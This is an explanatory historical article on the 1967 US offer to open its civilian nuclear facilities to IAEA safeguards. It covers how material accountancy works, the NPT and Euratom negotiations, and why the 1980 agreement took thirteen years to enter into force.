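# The US voluntary offer to place civilian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards

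## What is IAEA inspection, and what did the United States offer?

The US voluntary offer is a standing commitment to admit international inspectors to the country's civilian nuclear facilities, although no treaty obliges the United States to do so. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body founded in 1957. President Lyndon Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The draft treaty required only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their nuclear industries. Japan and several members of the European Community objected that this would place a commercial burden on their companies but not on American competitors, and Johnson made the offer to meet that objection. It took legal effect in December 1980 through an agreement between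 the United States and the IAEA that remains in force.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. They mainly cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, in the forms that lawyers call "source or special fissionable material". Most safeguards under the NPT follow a 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Its stated objective is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of material from peaceful use to weapons or "purposes unknown". A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb. The drafters also expected safeguards to deter diversion, since a government that expects early discovery has less reason to try.

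The basic method is bookkeeping, or material accountancy. A facility, or one section of a large facility, forms a "material balance area". The operator measures everything that crosses the boundary of that area and keeps a running total, the book inventory. From time to time the operator also measures everything actually on hand, the physical inventory. The national government runs the accounting system and reports the results to Vienna, and IAEA staff test the figures with measurements of their own. Book inventory minus physical inventory gives the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives the formula in a glossary entry:

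MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases, Y the sum of the decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The figures below are invented and describe one year at an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel.

| Invented example | Uranium (kg) | Measurement uncertainty, one standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured (PB) | 10,000 | 7 |
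| Receipts (X) | 5,000 | 1 |
| Shipments (Y) | 4,800 | 1 |
| Book inventory (PB + X − Y) | 10,200 | |
| Closing stock, measured (PE) | 10,188 | 7 |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | 12 | 10 |

The plant should hold 10,200 kg, but the operator finds 10,188 kg, so 12 kg is unaccounted for. If the four measurement errors in the right-hand column are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of 7² + 1² + 1² + 7², which is 10 kg. A gap of 12 kg is then 1.2 standard deviations, and ordinary measurement error would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. It would produce a gap of at least 40 kg only about once in 16,000 balances, so the operator would have to find the cause of a gap that size, which might be unrecorded waste, a clerical mistake or a theft.

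Operators of plants that handle powders, liquids and scrap therefore expect a MUF other than zero. The operator of a power reactor counts whole fuel assemblies, so the MUF should be exactly zero, as DOE notes. Any other result points to a problem, such as an accounting error. This difference makes a fuel plant harder to safeguard than a reactor.

Accountancy cannot detect a removal smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and it detects a larger one only at the next stocktaking. The model agreement therefore adds "containment and surveillance" as complementary measures, in practice mostly seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements while no inspector is present. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus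 on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The IAEA also made nearly 3,000 visits that year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian plants, describes a typical visit in *IAEA Safeguards*. Inspectors review the records, verify the inventory and recent transactions, and check the performance and calibration of the operator's instruments. They also service the IAEA's own equipment, take independent measurements and collect samples for laboratory analysis. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA says it offers only "credible assurances", not absolute ones.

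### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

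Article III requires inspections to verify that promise. Its first paragraph obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, solely to verify that the state is keeping its obligations under the treaty. The article places no matching duty on the five nuclear-weapon states, though American negotiators sought one. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, records that efforts to write safeguards for nuclear-weapon states into the treaty failed, and that by late 1967 the issue had become a serious obstacle to acceptance of the treaty by the major industrial countries.

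The second paragraph of Article III binds both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, but only as exporters. A member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards cover the material concerned. An American company could sell reactor fuel to a Japanese utility on condition that inspectors monitored the fuel in Japan, even though the IAEA did not inspect the American plant that made it.

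The imbalance is still visible in the IAEA's annual figures. The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, the kind that Article III requires. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, had agreements covering only specified items. The other five, the nuclear-weapon states, had voluntary offer agreements.

### Two kinds of agreement with different purposes

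Comprehensive agreements and voluntary offer agreements both follow the structure of INFCIRC/153, and long passages of the American agreement repeat it almost word for word. An inspector at a fuel plant would measure the same things with the same instruments under either kind of agreement. Article III of the American agreement requires the IAEA to use the procedures it follows at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states.

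Safeguards agreements differ in what the measurements are for. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA verifies a state's promise not to make nuclear weapons. It therefore looks for three things, listed in its glossary: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The state may not choose which plants to include. It may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and make clear that the material will not go into weapons while it is exempt.

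Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state offers some or all of its civilian facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA selects which of them to inspect. Inspectors check only whether material has been withdrawn from the selected facilities in a way the agreement does not allow. They do not verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, because the nuclear-weapon states never made one. The US agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, lets the United States take material out of a safeguarded plant and send it to a domestic destination that is not on the list of offered facilities, provided that it notifies the IAEA beforehand. The agreement places no limit on what the United States may then do with the material.

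Suppose 500 kg of uranium left the imaginary fuel plant for an undisclosed destination. If the plant were in Japan, the IAEA would have to treat the shipment as a possible diversion to weapons, and if it could not rule that out, its Board of Governors could take the case to the United Nations Security Council. If the plant were in the United States and the government had given notice, the IAEA would record the withdrawal and stop tracking the uranium. The United States would breach its safeguards agreement by failing to give notice, but it would not be the inspectors' job to determine whether the uranium ended up in a warhead.

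Although the inspections verified little, the United States and the IAEA gave a different reason for them in the preamble to their agreement. The United States had made its offer to encourage wide membership of the NPT, by showing non-nuclear-weapon states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The agreement's purpose "would thus differ necessarily" from the purposes of the IAEA's agreements with those states. Inspection in the United States was meant to show that an American company could operate with the same paperwork and inspectors' visits as a Japanese or German one, and what happened to the uranium afterwards hardly mattered for that purpose.

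The IAEA's annual conclusions show the same difference. For 75 of the states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The statement for 2025 uses the same wording for the five, as El Balad reported in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026).

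American officials sometimes describe the arrangement more generously. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* also says the IAEA confirms that a facility "is only being used for the declared peaceful purpose". The IAEA can confirm this only while the facility remains selected for inspection and the material remains in it.

### The offer in outline

Johnson said that once safeguards applied under the NPT, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to "all nuclear activities" in the country, except those that bore directly on national security. Under the agreement that followed, the United States decides which facilities are eligible and gives the IAEA a list. The IAEA decides which of these, if any, to inspect. The United States can add or remove facilities whenever it sees fit.

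The main dates are these:

- 2 December 1967: Johnson announces the offer. The United Kingdom announces a similar one two days later.
- 5 March 1970: the NPT enters into force.
- 18 November 1977: the United States and the IAEA sign their agreement, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/288.
- 9 December 1980: the agreement enters into force, and the United States submits a list of more than 200 eligible facilities.
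- 2009: an Additional Protocol, which widens the information and access that the United States gives, enters into force. The IAEA, on its page for *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*, dates its circular with the protocol's text to 9 March of that year.
- Since then: the agreement has stayed in force, and the IAEA continues to report every year on the facilities it has selected.

As Johnson worded it, the offer covered the whole civilian nuclear industry, not only the power reactors that short accounts often mention. The list of eligible facilities has included plants that enrich uranium, plants that make fuel, and government-owned sites run by the Department of Energy. Mines and ore mills fall outside the agreement, as they fall outside the main safeguards procedures everywhere else. In early 1981 the IAEA made its first selection, two commercial reactors and a fuel fabrication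 plant, and in 1983 it added a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. An outsider learns little about a company's trade secrets by counting fuel assemblies at a standard reactor. But manufacturers do have processes to hide in enrichment and fuel fabrication, where accountancy also requires the most measuring, so an offer limited to reactors would have left out much of the burden that Japan and the Europeans had complained about.

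The main dispute is over how much of that burden American companies came to share. According to the NRC, the list had grown to close to 300 facilities by December 2020, and the IAEA had selected about 20 for inspection in the forty years since the agreement took effect. Inspectors were then visiting one, a government store for nuclear material in South Carolina. Four commercial plants were submitting accounts but not receiving routine inspections. Being on the list puts very little burden on a company, because the IAEA does not have to apply safeguards at a facility until it selects it.

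Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) attributes the low numbers mainly to cost. Safeguards are expensive, and inspecting one more plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons would usually add little or nothing to anyone's security. That is a good reason for the IAEA not to inspect, but it does not help foreign competitors whose plants are still inspected, and some governments have kept asking for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states on grounds of equity. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the American and British offers were "instrumental" in persuading key industrial countries to accept the NPT, which happened more than a decade before any inspector entered an American plant under the agreement.

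## Why did the offer come in 1967?

By late 1967 the inspection article was the most difficult unresolved part of the draft NPT, and the United States could make few concessions without another government's agreement. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its territory, so it would not sign a treaty that put the nuclear-weapon states under the same duty as everyone else. The United States could still open its own plants to inspection without changing the treaty text. American officials proposed this in February 1967, and allied governments knew of it by September. When Johnson made the offer public in December, the negotiators were stuck mainly on a different problem, the status of Western Europe's own nuclear inspectorate.

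### What the objectors meant by discrimination

Governments used the word "discrimination" for two grievances, one about trade and one about status. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the trade grievance was that inspections would make plants less efficient to run, and that inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn industrial secrets.

Canada made the commercial complaint most directly. In February 1967 its diplomats said that Canadian industry might suffer commercially if it had to accept IAEA safeguards "while their competitors did not". The phrase comes from a secret history of the negotiations by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the American agency that led them, since released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Canada also said it might be satisfied if the United States and the United Kingdom accepted safeguards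 too.

West Germany worried more about industrial espionage, because IAEA inspectors could come from any member country, including the Soviet Union's allies. On 1 February George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, warned that the Germans would raise the danger of spying by East Europeans. A week later Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, told American officials that there must be no discrimination against his country in peaceful nuclear development. William Foster, ACDA's director, replied that a host government had a say in the nationalities of an inspection team. The Germans also believed that weapons programmes gave American industry a technical "spin-off" that West Germany would never get. ACDA gave them material to show that the benefit had been small.

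Japan objected to the inspection rules themselves. In September, Ambassador Tanaka told Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that the treaty would prevent changes to them. According to a later part of the ACDA history (U.S. Department of State, 2018), he proposed instead that the treaty say only that safeguards would check the flow of material. He accepted that inspectors might have to enter a facility to verify the material in it, but he did not want to give the Soviet Union grounds to demand inspection of every facility.

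These fears were predictions, because the IAEA had only 12 inspectors in March 1967, as Foster told his Soviet counterpart, and hardly any manufacturer could have known what regular inspections would cost. Some of the fear also concerned competition from France, which already had nuclear weapons and had said that it would not sign the treaty. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, thought that France might escape inspection altogether and "gain a commercial advantage by attracting nuclear investment". An American diplomat told Gaja that he doubted investors would behave that way, but the worry came up repeatedly in Rome, Bonn and Brussels. Opening American plants to inspection would not help an Italian company compete with a French one.

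Italy and West Germany would have resented their lower rank under the treaty even if inspections had placed no burden on them. Italy's ambassador in Washington, Sergio Fenoaltea, said in February that the treaty could leave his country "in a position of permanent inferiority". Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, answered that if Italy wanted to end discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, it was rejecting non-proliferation itself. Later that month Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger of West Germany spoke publicly of "nuclear complicity" between Washington and Moscow. His government then asked for a special status in the treaty for "civil nuclear powers", meaning countries with reactors but no bombs.

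In a letter to Rusk in October, Brandt accepted that the treaty would divide states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, at least "for the time being". But he did not accept that it had to extend this inequality to industry by "placing controls only on them concerning peaceful uses". A voluntary American offer could answer the objection about industry, and Brandt had more or less stopped contesting the division itself. India still contested it. Its negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, called one-sided safeguards discriminatory and wanted the nuclear powers to stop making material for bombs, which inspecting American power stations would not achieve.

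### Euratom's rival claim

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, already had its own safeguards system and inspectors in its six member countries: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It also legally owned all the fissionable material in civilian use in those countries. At four Euratom facilities, officials of the host country needed Euratom's consent to carry out an inspection.

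Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons wanted Euratom to go on inspecting their plants while the IAEA only checked that Euratom's system worked, an arrangement they called "verification". They argued that two sets of inspectors would double the burden, and that France, which did not have to accept IAEA inspections, might stop cooperating with partners that did. Heinrich Knappstein, the West German ambassador in Washington, said that a treaty that did not treat Euratom's safeguards as equivalent to the IAEA's would "deprive Euratom of one of its essential foundations".

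Soviet negotiators replied that Euratom was "self-inspection", because members of one military alliance would be inspecting each other. The Egyptian delegate in Geneva also objected, saying that non-aligned countries would never accept IAEA inspectors for themselves while Western Europe had Euratom inspectors. American officials had promised their allies to protect Euratom, but they also wanted a single worldwide system. Fisher expected the IAEA to rely heavily on Euratom's work in practice, whatever the treaty said, because the agency would have too few people to do otherwise.

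### A treaty with a blank article

The simplest solution was to leave inspections out of the treaty. Alexei Roshchin, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, offered this more than once, remarking that the article had been an American idea. American officials considered safeguards a "key element in the effort to curb nuclear proliferation", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. They also had to consider the Senate. John Pastore of Rhode Island, a leading member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, doubted that it would approve a treaty without safeguards.

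The fairest solution was to give every member the same duty to accept safeguards. Canada suggested this in 1966, and Sweden called for the same safeguards on all states in early 1967. Washington argued against the idea. On 28 July 1966, Fisher told the disarmament conference in Geneva that inspecting a nuclear-weapon state's civilian plants would not be useful unless that state also stopped producing material for weapons. A government free to make plutonium for bombs in military reactors has no need to divert it from civilian ones. The British did not want inspectors in their civilian plants at that stage either.

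The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in a separate summary of the period that the treaty had to be negotiable and Moscow would not accept safeguards on its territory, so the United States could do no more about the charge of discrimination than make its own offer and ask the British to join it. The Germans reached much the same conclusion. Brandt wrote in October that they had given up their demand for universal safeguards, and then their demand that the treaty lay down a principle of non-discrimination, "in consideration of the Soviet demands".

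The remaining issue was Euratom's safeguards. On 31 March 1967 the Americans showed their allies a draft that let the IAEA verify another international safeguards system. But if the two organisations reached no agreement within three years, IAEA safeguards would apply directly. The Europeans called this the "guillotine" and made the Americans soften it. Roshchin rejected the softened version on 25 April and said that the Soviet Union could not accept Euratom safeguards in the treaty even if the IAEA verified them.

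Foster decided to proceed without Article III. NATO's council agreed in May that he could present an incomplete treaty. Moscow took most of the summer to reply, and in August the US and Soviet governments put identical drafts before the Geneva conference with Article III left blank.

The Soviet delegation produced a compromise on 1 September. Like the final Article III, it bound only the non-nuclear-weapon states and limited safeguards to checking that those states kept their treaty promises. It also allowed countries to make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let Euratom's members make one together without the text naming Euratom. Foster thought this was the best deal available. The German and Italian ambassadors to NATO called the compromise discriminatory and worse than the American draft, partly because it did not clearly allow verification.

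Fisher told Rusk in early October that Rusk and the president had one question left to decide, whether to insist on spelling out a special arrangement for Euratom. Insisting, he warned, "may well result in our not obtaining a non-proliferation treaty". In Bonn, two senior members of the government reportedly advised Kiesinger on 12 October to sink the treaty, but Brandt persuaded him to take a milder line. Belgium asked for an assurance about American nuclear fuel, because the treaty would bar the United States from supplying it if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree in time. The Americans would say only that they expected agreement.

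On 2 November the United States offered a new text that conceded as much to the Europeans as it thought feasible. The Soviet Union replied on 18 November, accepting nearly all of the text but insisting on a single system of control by the IAEA. Rusk then asked the allies to choose among three wordings: his own of 2 November, a Soviet suggestion of 9 November, and a British one. Canada, Denmark and Norway could accept all three, and Japan had no strong objection to any. West Germany, Italy and Belgium favoured the American text, which the Soviet Union had turned down.

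The German position had meanwhile hardened. Fisher concluded in late November that Bonn wanted "verification" to mean that the IAEA "cannot have any inspectors at all in the EURATOM area". He thought the United States could not defend this, because it would signal to the world that the West was unwilling to accept inspection.

### Where the idea came from

The United States had already opened a few of its reactors to IAEA inspection, starting with small research reactors in 1962 and adding the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, in 1964. In February 1967, Foster tried to calm Brandt's worries about espionage by telling him that Washington had had no problem with the reactors it had submitted voluntarily. But a handful of reactors chosen by the US government showed little about how inspection would burden a whole industry, and the complaints continued.

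A much broader idea was also under discussion by 1964. In an interview held by the LBJ Presidential Library (1968), Fisher connected it with Johnson's announcement in April 1964 of cuts in the production of fissionable material. The Americans had been willing to negotiate a treaty that put all such material under safeguards, provided other countries did the same. "We'd put our own under and the other countries put theirs under," he recalled.

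Officials disagreed about how hard to press for safeguards. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programme, wanted the president's message to the Geneva conference in January 1966 to include a commitment to apply safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities. Foster and Fisher blocked it, arguing that the British and the Italians would object. Six months later, Fisher argued in Geneva against applying safeguards to the nuclear powers' civilian plants at all.

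The same two men then led the agency that proposed the offer. On 21 February 1967 ACDA asked the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials to agree that the United States should invite the IAEA to inspect its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty under negotiation had changed. The American draft of 1966 would have accepted either the IAEA or an equivalent system, so little would have changed for Euratom's members. From November 1966 Soviet negotiators insisted on the IAEA alone, which increased the burden on the allies and strengthened their objections. Fisher told Rusk on 25 February that the allies would find safeguards easier to accept if they knew that the United States was considering accepting them too, and he recommended that the president act. He did not claim that inspecting American plants would improve security. He had already sounded out Congress, where Pastore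 and Representative Chet Holifield, both Democrats on the atomic energy committee, were in favour.

Johnson did not announce the offer for another nine months, but his diplomats used the idea in private. On 13 September the West German ambassador to NATO told his colleagues that the "Anglo-American safeguards offer" had made the earlier American draft less discriminatory. His Canadian colleague said at the same meeting that Canada would reconsider its objections if the two governments made the undertaking public. In October Italy said it was still not satisfied. Foster assured Knappstein on 12 October that Euratom would not have to accept more than the United States would if it made the offer. Brandt wrote soon afterwards that West Germany could accept an arrangement in which the United States and Britain volunteered for controls and France stayed under Euratom's. Brandt's letter and the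 Canadian statement came close to setting out the terms of a bargain, but both depended on the United States and Britain making an offer they had so far only discussed.

### The speech of 2 December

Johnson made the offer on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which scientists had achieved in Chicago. He used the commemoration to appeal for the treaty, saying that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He promised that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would allow the IAEA to apply them to its own nuclear activities, except those "with direct national security significance".

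The comparison with other countries was fair for owners of civilian plants but less exact for governments, because the United States would keep making nuclear weapons at the sites it excluded from the offer. The wording also did not specify who would decide which activities had "direct" significance for national security.

The most important factor in the offer's timing was its condition that other countries accept safeguards first. In December 1967 there was no treaty, nor even an agreed inspection article, so Johnson's offer changed nothing at any American plant. The condition protected the United States from opening its industry to inspection while its competitors held out. It also gave the holdouts a reason to sign, because inspectors would come to the United States only once the treaty was working.

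Newspapers reported the promise as a count of reactors. Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), an agency report in a New Zealand daily, described an offer to open more than 80 American reactors, government and private. It cited "reliable sources" for the claim that only six, all in military establishments, would stay closed. The count makes the exclusion look small, at about one reactor in fifteen, but it leaves out the enrichment and fuel plants and counts a military reactor the same as a university research reactor.

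Two other claims in the same report need correcting. Washington officials called this the first time the United States had publicly offered to put its nuclear facilities under international inspection. That was true for the industry as a whole, but inspectors had been visiting individual reactors for years. The report also says the promise surprised diplomats. The date may have surprised them, since Washington went ahead before all its allies had replied to Rusk's question about the three wordings, but the offer itself could not have surprised the NATO ambassadors who had been discussing it since September.

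### Bonn, Rome, Tokyo and Moscow

The first reactions were warm. President Giuseppe Saragat of Italy welcomed the speech at once, and Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". On 5 December, the day after the British made their own offer, Fisher told Johnson that the official response in Germany and Italy had been very favourable. He hoped it would soften their positions on the treaty text.

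The American offer did not immediately satisfy West Germany. When NATO's council met on 6 December, West Germany still regarded the American text of 2 November as the only one of three that might lead to an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, but it wanted further assurances. It wanted safeguards to apply only to materials. It wanted talks between Euratom and the IAEA to start as soon as states had signed the treaty, without a Soviet veto, and the United States to take their progress into account before ratifying. It also asked for safeguards to be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory", a point that the speech announcing the offer four days earlier had been meant to settle. Belgium and Luxembourg backed the same text without asking for assurances, and the Dutch were willing to accept it. Italy could not support any of the three texts.

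Japan needed less persuading about the text. On 5 December, Fisher listed it among the countries that would accept any of the wordings, but the American embassy in Tokyo had reported that position on 27 November, before Johnson spoke. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says that Japan and West Germany both publicly stressed the importance of the offers. Those statements are good evidence that the offer helped ministers defend the treaty at home, but weaker evidence that it changed their minds.

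Moscow made no matching offer, and the draft article did not require one. Moscow and the Europeans still had to agree on Euratom, and the Geneva conference went into recess on 14 December with Article III unwritten. On 18 January 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a complete draft, which now included an inspection article. Johnson's promise stayed outside the treaty and would not bind the United States without a separate agreement with the IAEA.

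## Why did the promise take thirteen years to carry out?

Johnson's promise could not take effect until the United States and the IAEA had concluded an agreement. That agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years and a week after his speech. About five and a half of those years passed between March 1971, when an IAEA committee finished the standard rules for NPT safeguards, and September 1976, when the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the American agreement. The Senate later kept the text for 29 months, less than half as long.

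| Stage | From | To | Months (rounded) | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the NPT to enter into force | 2 December 1967 | 5 March 1970 | 27 | 17% |
| Writing the standard safeguards rules | March 1970 | March 1971 | 12 | 8% |
| Preparing the American agreement | March 1971 | 17 September 1976 | 66 | 42% |
| From Board approval to signature | 17 September 1976 | 18 November 1977 | 14 | 9% |
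| From signature to the Senate | 18 November 1977 | 9 February 1978 | 3 | 2% |
| In the Senate | 9 February 1978 | 2 July 1980 | 29 | 19% |
| From Senate consent to entry into force | 2 July 1980 | 9 December 1980 | 5 | 3% |

### The cost of inspecting everything

Johnson's offer applied only "when such safeguards are applied under the treaty", words that President Jimmy Carter (1978) repeated in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*. When the NPT took effect in March 1970, the IAEA still had no standard rules for the inspections the treaty required. Its Board set up a Safeguards Committee to draft them, and nearly 50 governments took part.

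The committee's task was to advise on agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, but the American and British offers soon complicated its work. The treaty would give the IAEA many more plants to inspect, and according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, paying for this was one of the hardest problems the committee faced. The governments realised that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. If the IAEA inspected them all, it would have to double its safeguards budget.

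The estimate that the budget would double was rough, because it was based on a count of facilities and assumed that the average American or British plant would cost as much to inspect as the average plant elsewhere. Fuel plants take more work to inspect than reactors, so a different mix of plants could have raised or lowered the figure. But even half the estimated increase would have been a lot to spend on inspections that could not show whether the United States was making bombs. The IAEA's members pay for its safeguards, so the governments that had complained about unequal treatment would have had to help pay for the inspections meant to address it.

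### The Australian compromise

Several non-nuclear-weapon states, led by Australia, proposed a cheaper way to achieve the offers' purpose. The IAEA could show that American companies faced the same burden as foreign ones by inspecting only the American plants where the burden might affect competition.

Under the proposal, the IAEA would carry out full inspections at an American or British facility only if the facility was of advanced design or was "sensitive in terms of international competition". It could apply less than full inspection to all other eligible facilities.

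To illustrate the possible savings with invented figures, suppose the IAEA had to inspect 200 plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, at a cost of one unit each, and another 200 were eligible in the United States and Britain. Inspecting all 400 would raise the bill from 200 units to 400. If only 20 of the American and British plants met either test, and lighter treatment of the other 180 cost a tenth of a unit each, the bill would be 238 units.

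The two tests suited the complaint about trade. A power station sells most of its electricity at home, while a fuel manufacturer may compete for orders abroad, and the owner of a plant with a new design has the most secrets to lose. But someone would have to judge which designs were advanced and which markets were competitive, and a design that was advanced in 1971 might be ordinary by the time inspectors arrived.

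Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal. All three had objected to one-sided inspections in 1967, so their support is good evidence that they did not need inspections at every American plant. This matters when judging the small number of American plants inspected later, because the main objectors had agreed from the start that most plants would not need full inspection, though not that most would escape safeguards altogether.

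### How the Reporting Protocol came about

Australia and several other important non-nuclear-weapon states also proposed in the committee that every eligible facility bear some burden. Otherwise, only a few American companies would receive inspectors.

In later consultations, governments worked out what the lighter burden might be. A facility that the IAEA had not selected for full safeguards would be spared only the routine inspections. Its operator would still send the agency design information, let inspectors visit to check it, keep accounting records and submit reports.

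The IAEA feared that all this would overwhelm its staff. Under the text that emerged, a plant that moved nuclear material every month would have to send in twelve reports of inventory changes a year for each material balance area, and another report after each stocktaking. The IAEA would have to send the United States two statements of book inventory a year for each area. With more than 200 American facilities eligible, that would have meant over 400 statements a year, even if each facility had only one area.

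The negotiators solved the problem by letting the IAEA make a second selection from the facilities it had not chosen for full safeguards. It could choose any number of them, including all or none, to submit design information and accounts. The negotiators put these duties in a separate document, the Reporting Protocol, partly to make drafting easier. This also kept the duties distinct from "safeguards", a term that included routine inspections in the main agreement.

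This protected the IAEA's staff but gave up most of what Australia and the others had asked for. They wanted every eligible facility to carry a burden, but the Protocol only allowed the IAEA to impose that burden.

The Protocol also let inspectors study a plant's layout and accounts before selecting it for full safeguards. Most of the arrangements they had made would carry over, so the IAEA could begin full inspections faster than at a plant it knew nothing about.

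### Five and a half years to reach the Board

The Safeguards Committee finished the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, by March 1971, and the Board approved it. Austria and Finland soon negotiated their own agreements, and American and British negotiators drew on these as well as the model. Much of the American text therefore existed almost ten years before it took effect, and the drafters could copy many provisions unchanged.

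The negotiators had to rewrite some provisions to suit the terms of the American offer. They could leave reporting on imports and exports of nuclear material largely to separate commitments the United States had already made.

Adapting a finished model does not seem enough to explain five and a half years. The consultations over lighter duties must have taken some of that time, though the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation does not date them. Johnson's condition probably mattered more. The preamble to the agreement restated it as a promise to admit inspectors once safeguards were "being generally applied" under the treaty, and the word "generally" made the condition stricter than it had been in his speech. A few early agreements with countries such as Austria and Finland would hardly have met it.

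West Germany did not ratify the NPT until 1975 and Japan not until 1976, the year the Board approved the American agreement. The dates suggest that Washington waited until its main competitors had committed themselves, but do not prove that it delayed the agreement on purpose. According to Carter, Presidents Nixon and Ford both reaffirmed the offer. Doing so required little of them while many important industrial countries had yet to accept safeguards under the treaty.

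The Board considered the text in September 1976. The IAEA's director general told the Board he would follow the Australian tests in choosing facilities for full safeguards. He also said the IAEA would take into account the need to avoid discriminating among American companies.

These two aims could conflict. If the IAEA inspected one American fuel manufacturer but not its domestic rivals, it would put that company at the same kind of disadvantage that Johnson had promised to remove between countries. The negotiators had dealt with this in Article 2 of the agreement, which requires the IAEA to take account of the US government's duty to treat similar companies alike. The article does not mention advanced designs or international competition, so the foreign governments had to rely on the director general's assurance for those.

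The Board authorised the Director General by consensus to conclude the agreement, but the two sides did not sign it until 18 November 1977, fourteen months later. The change of president from Ford to Carter in January 1977 may account for part of that delay.

### Twenty-nine months in the Senate

Carter sent the agreement and its Protocol to the Senate on 9 February 1978 and asked for action "at an early date". He argued that it would encourage more countries to join the NPT and would fulfil a long-standing American commitment. The Senate had not voted when that Congress ended in January 1979.

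The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had the agreement studied before it acted. In May 1979, *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (Donnelly and Labowitz, 1979) analysed the text and assessed how American officials had negotiated it. The committee held a hearing on 22 June, sixteen months after Carter's request (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *IAEA safeguards agreement*, 1979), and another on 11 December (*U.S.-IAEA treaty*, 1980). The full Senate gave its consent on 2 July 1980.

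More than half of the 29 months had passed before the June hearing. That delay and the unanimous vote suggest low priority more than determined opposition. Some senators may still have had doubts, since the Senate attached several understandings to its consent, and these may have won over members who would otherwise have objected. Even if the Senate had consented within a month, Johnson's promise would still have taken more than ten years to carry out.

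Some doubts about inspections dated from the NPT itself. When the committee recommended that treaty in 1968, it complained that it had received "no completely satisfactory answer" about whether safeguards would work, as it recalled in its report *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). It supported the treaty anyway because it saw a chance to create a worldwide system of compulsory safeguards. That doubt was about catching cheats in other countries, whereas admitting inspectors to American plants raised the problem of protecting secrets.

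DTIRP, the Defense Department's programme for preparing sites for treaty inspections, later said the main American security concern was that IAEA inspectors might learn classified and proprietary information. The concern covered both private and government plants, and DTIRP attributed the risk to the amount of access inspectors received. DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* was online in 2006, so it is better evidence of the department's settled view than of what officials feared in 1979. The concern closely resembles the allies' worry about industrial secrets in 1967. American companies with advanced processes had the same commercial reason to be careful about visitors, and the government also had weapons secrets to protect.

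### What the Senate asked for

One of the understandings attached to the Senate's consent in July 1980 called on the president to set up a suitable mechanism for government agencies to manage the agreement together. An understanding is a statement of how the United States interprets a treaty or intends to carry it out, and it does not change the treaty's text.

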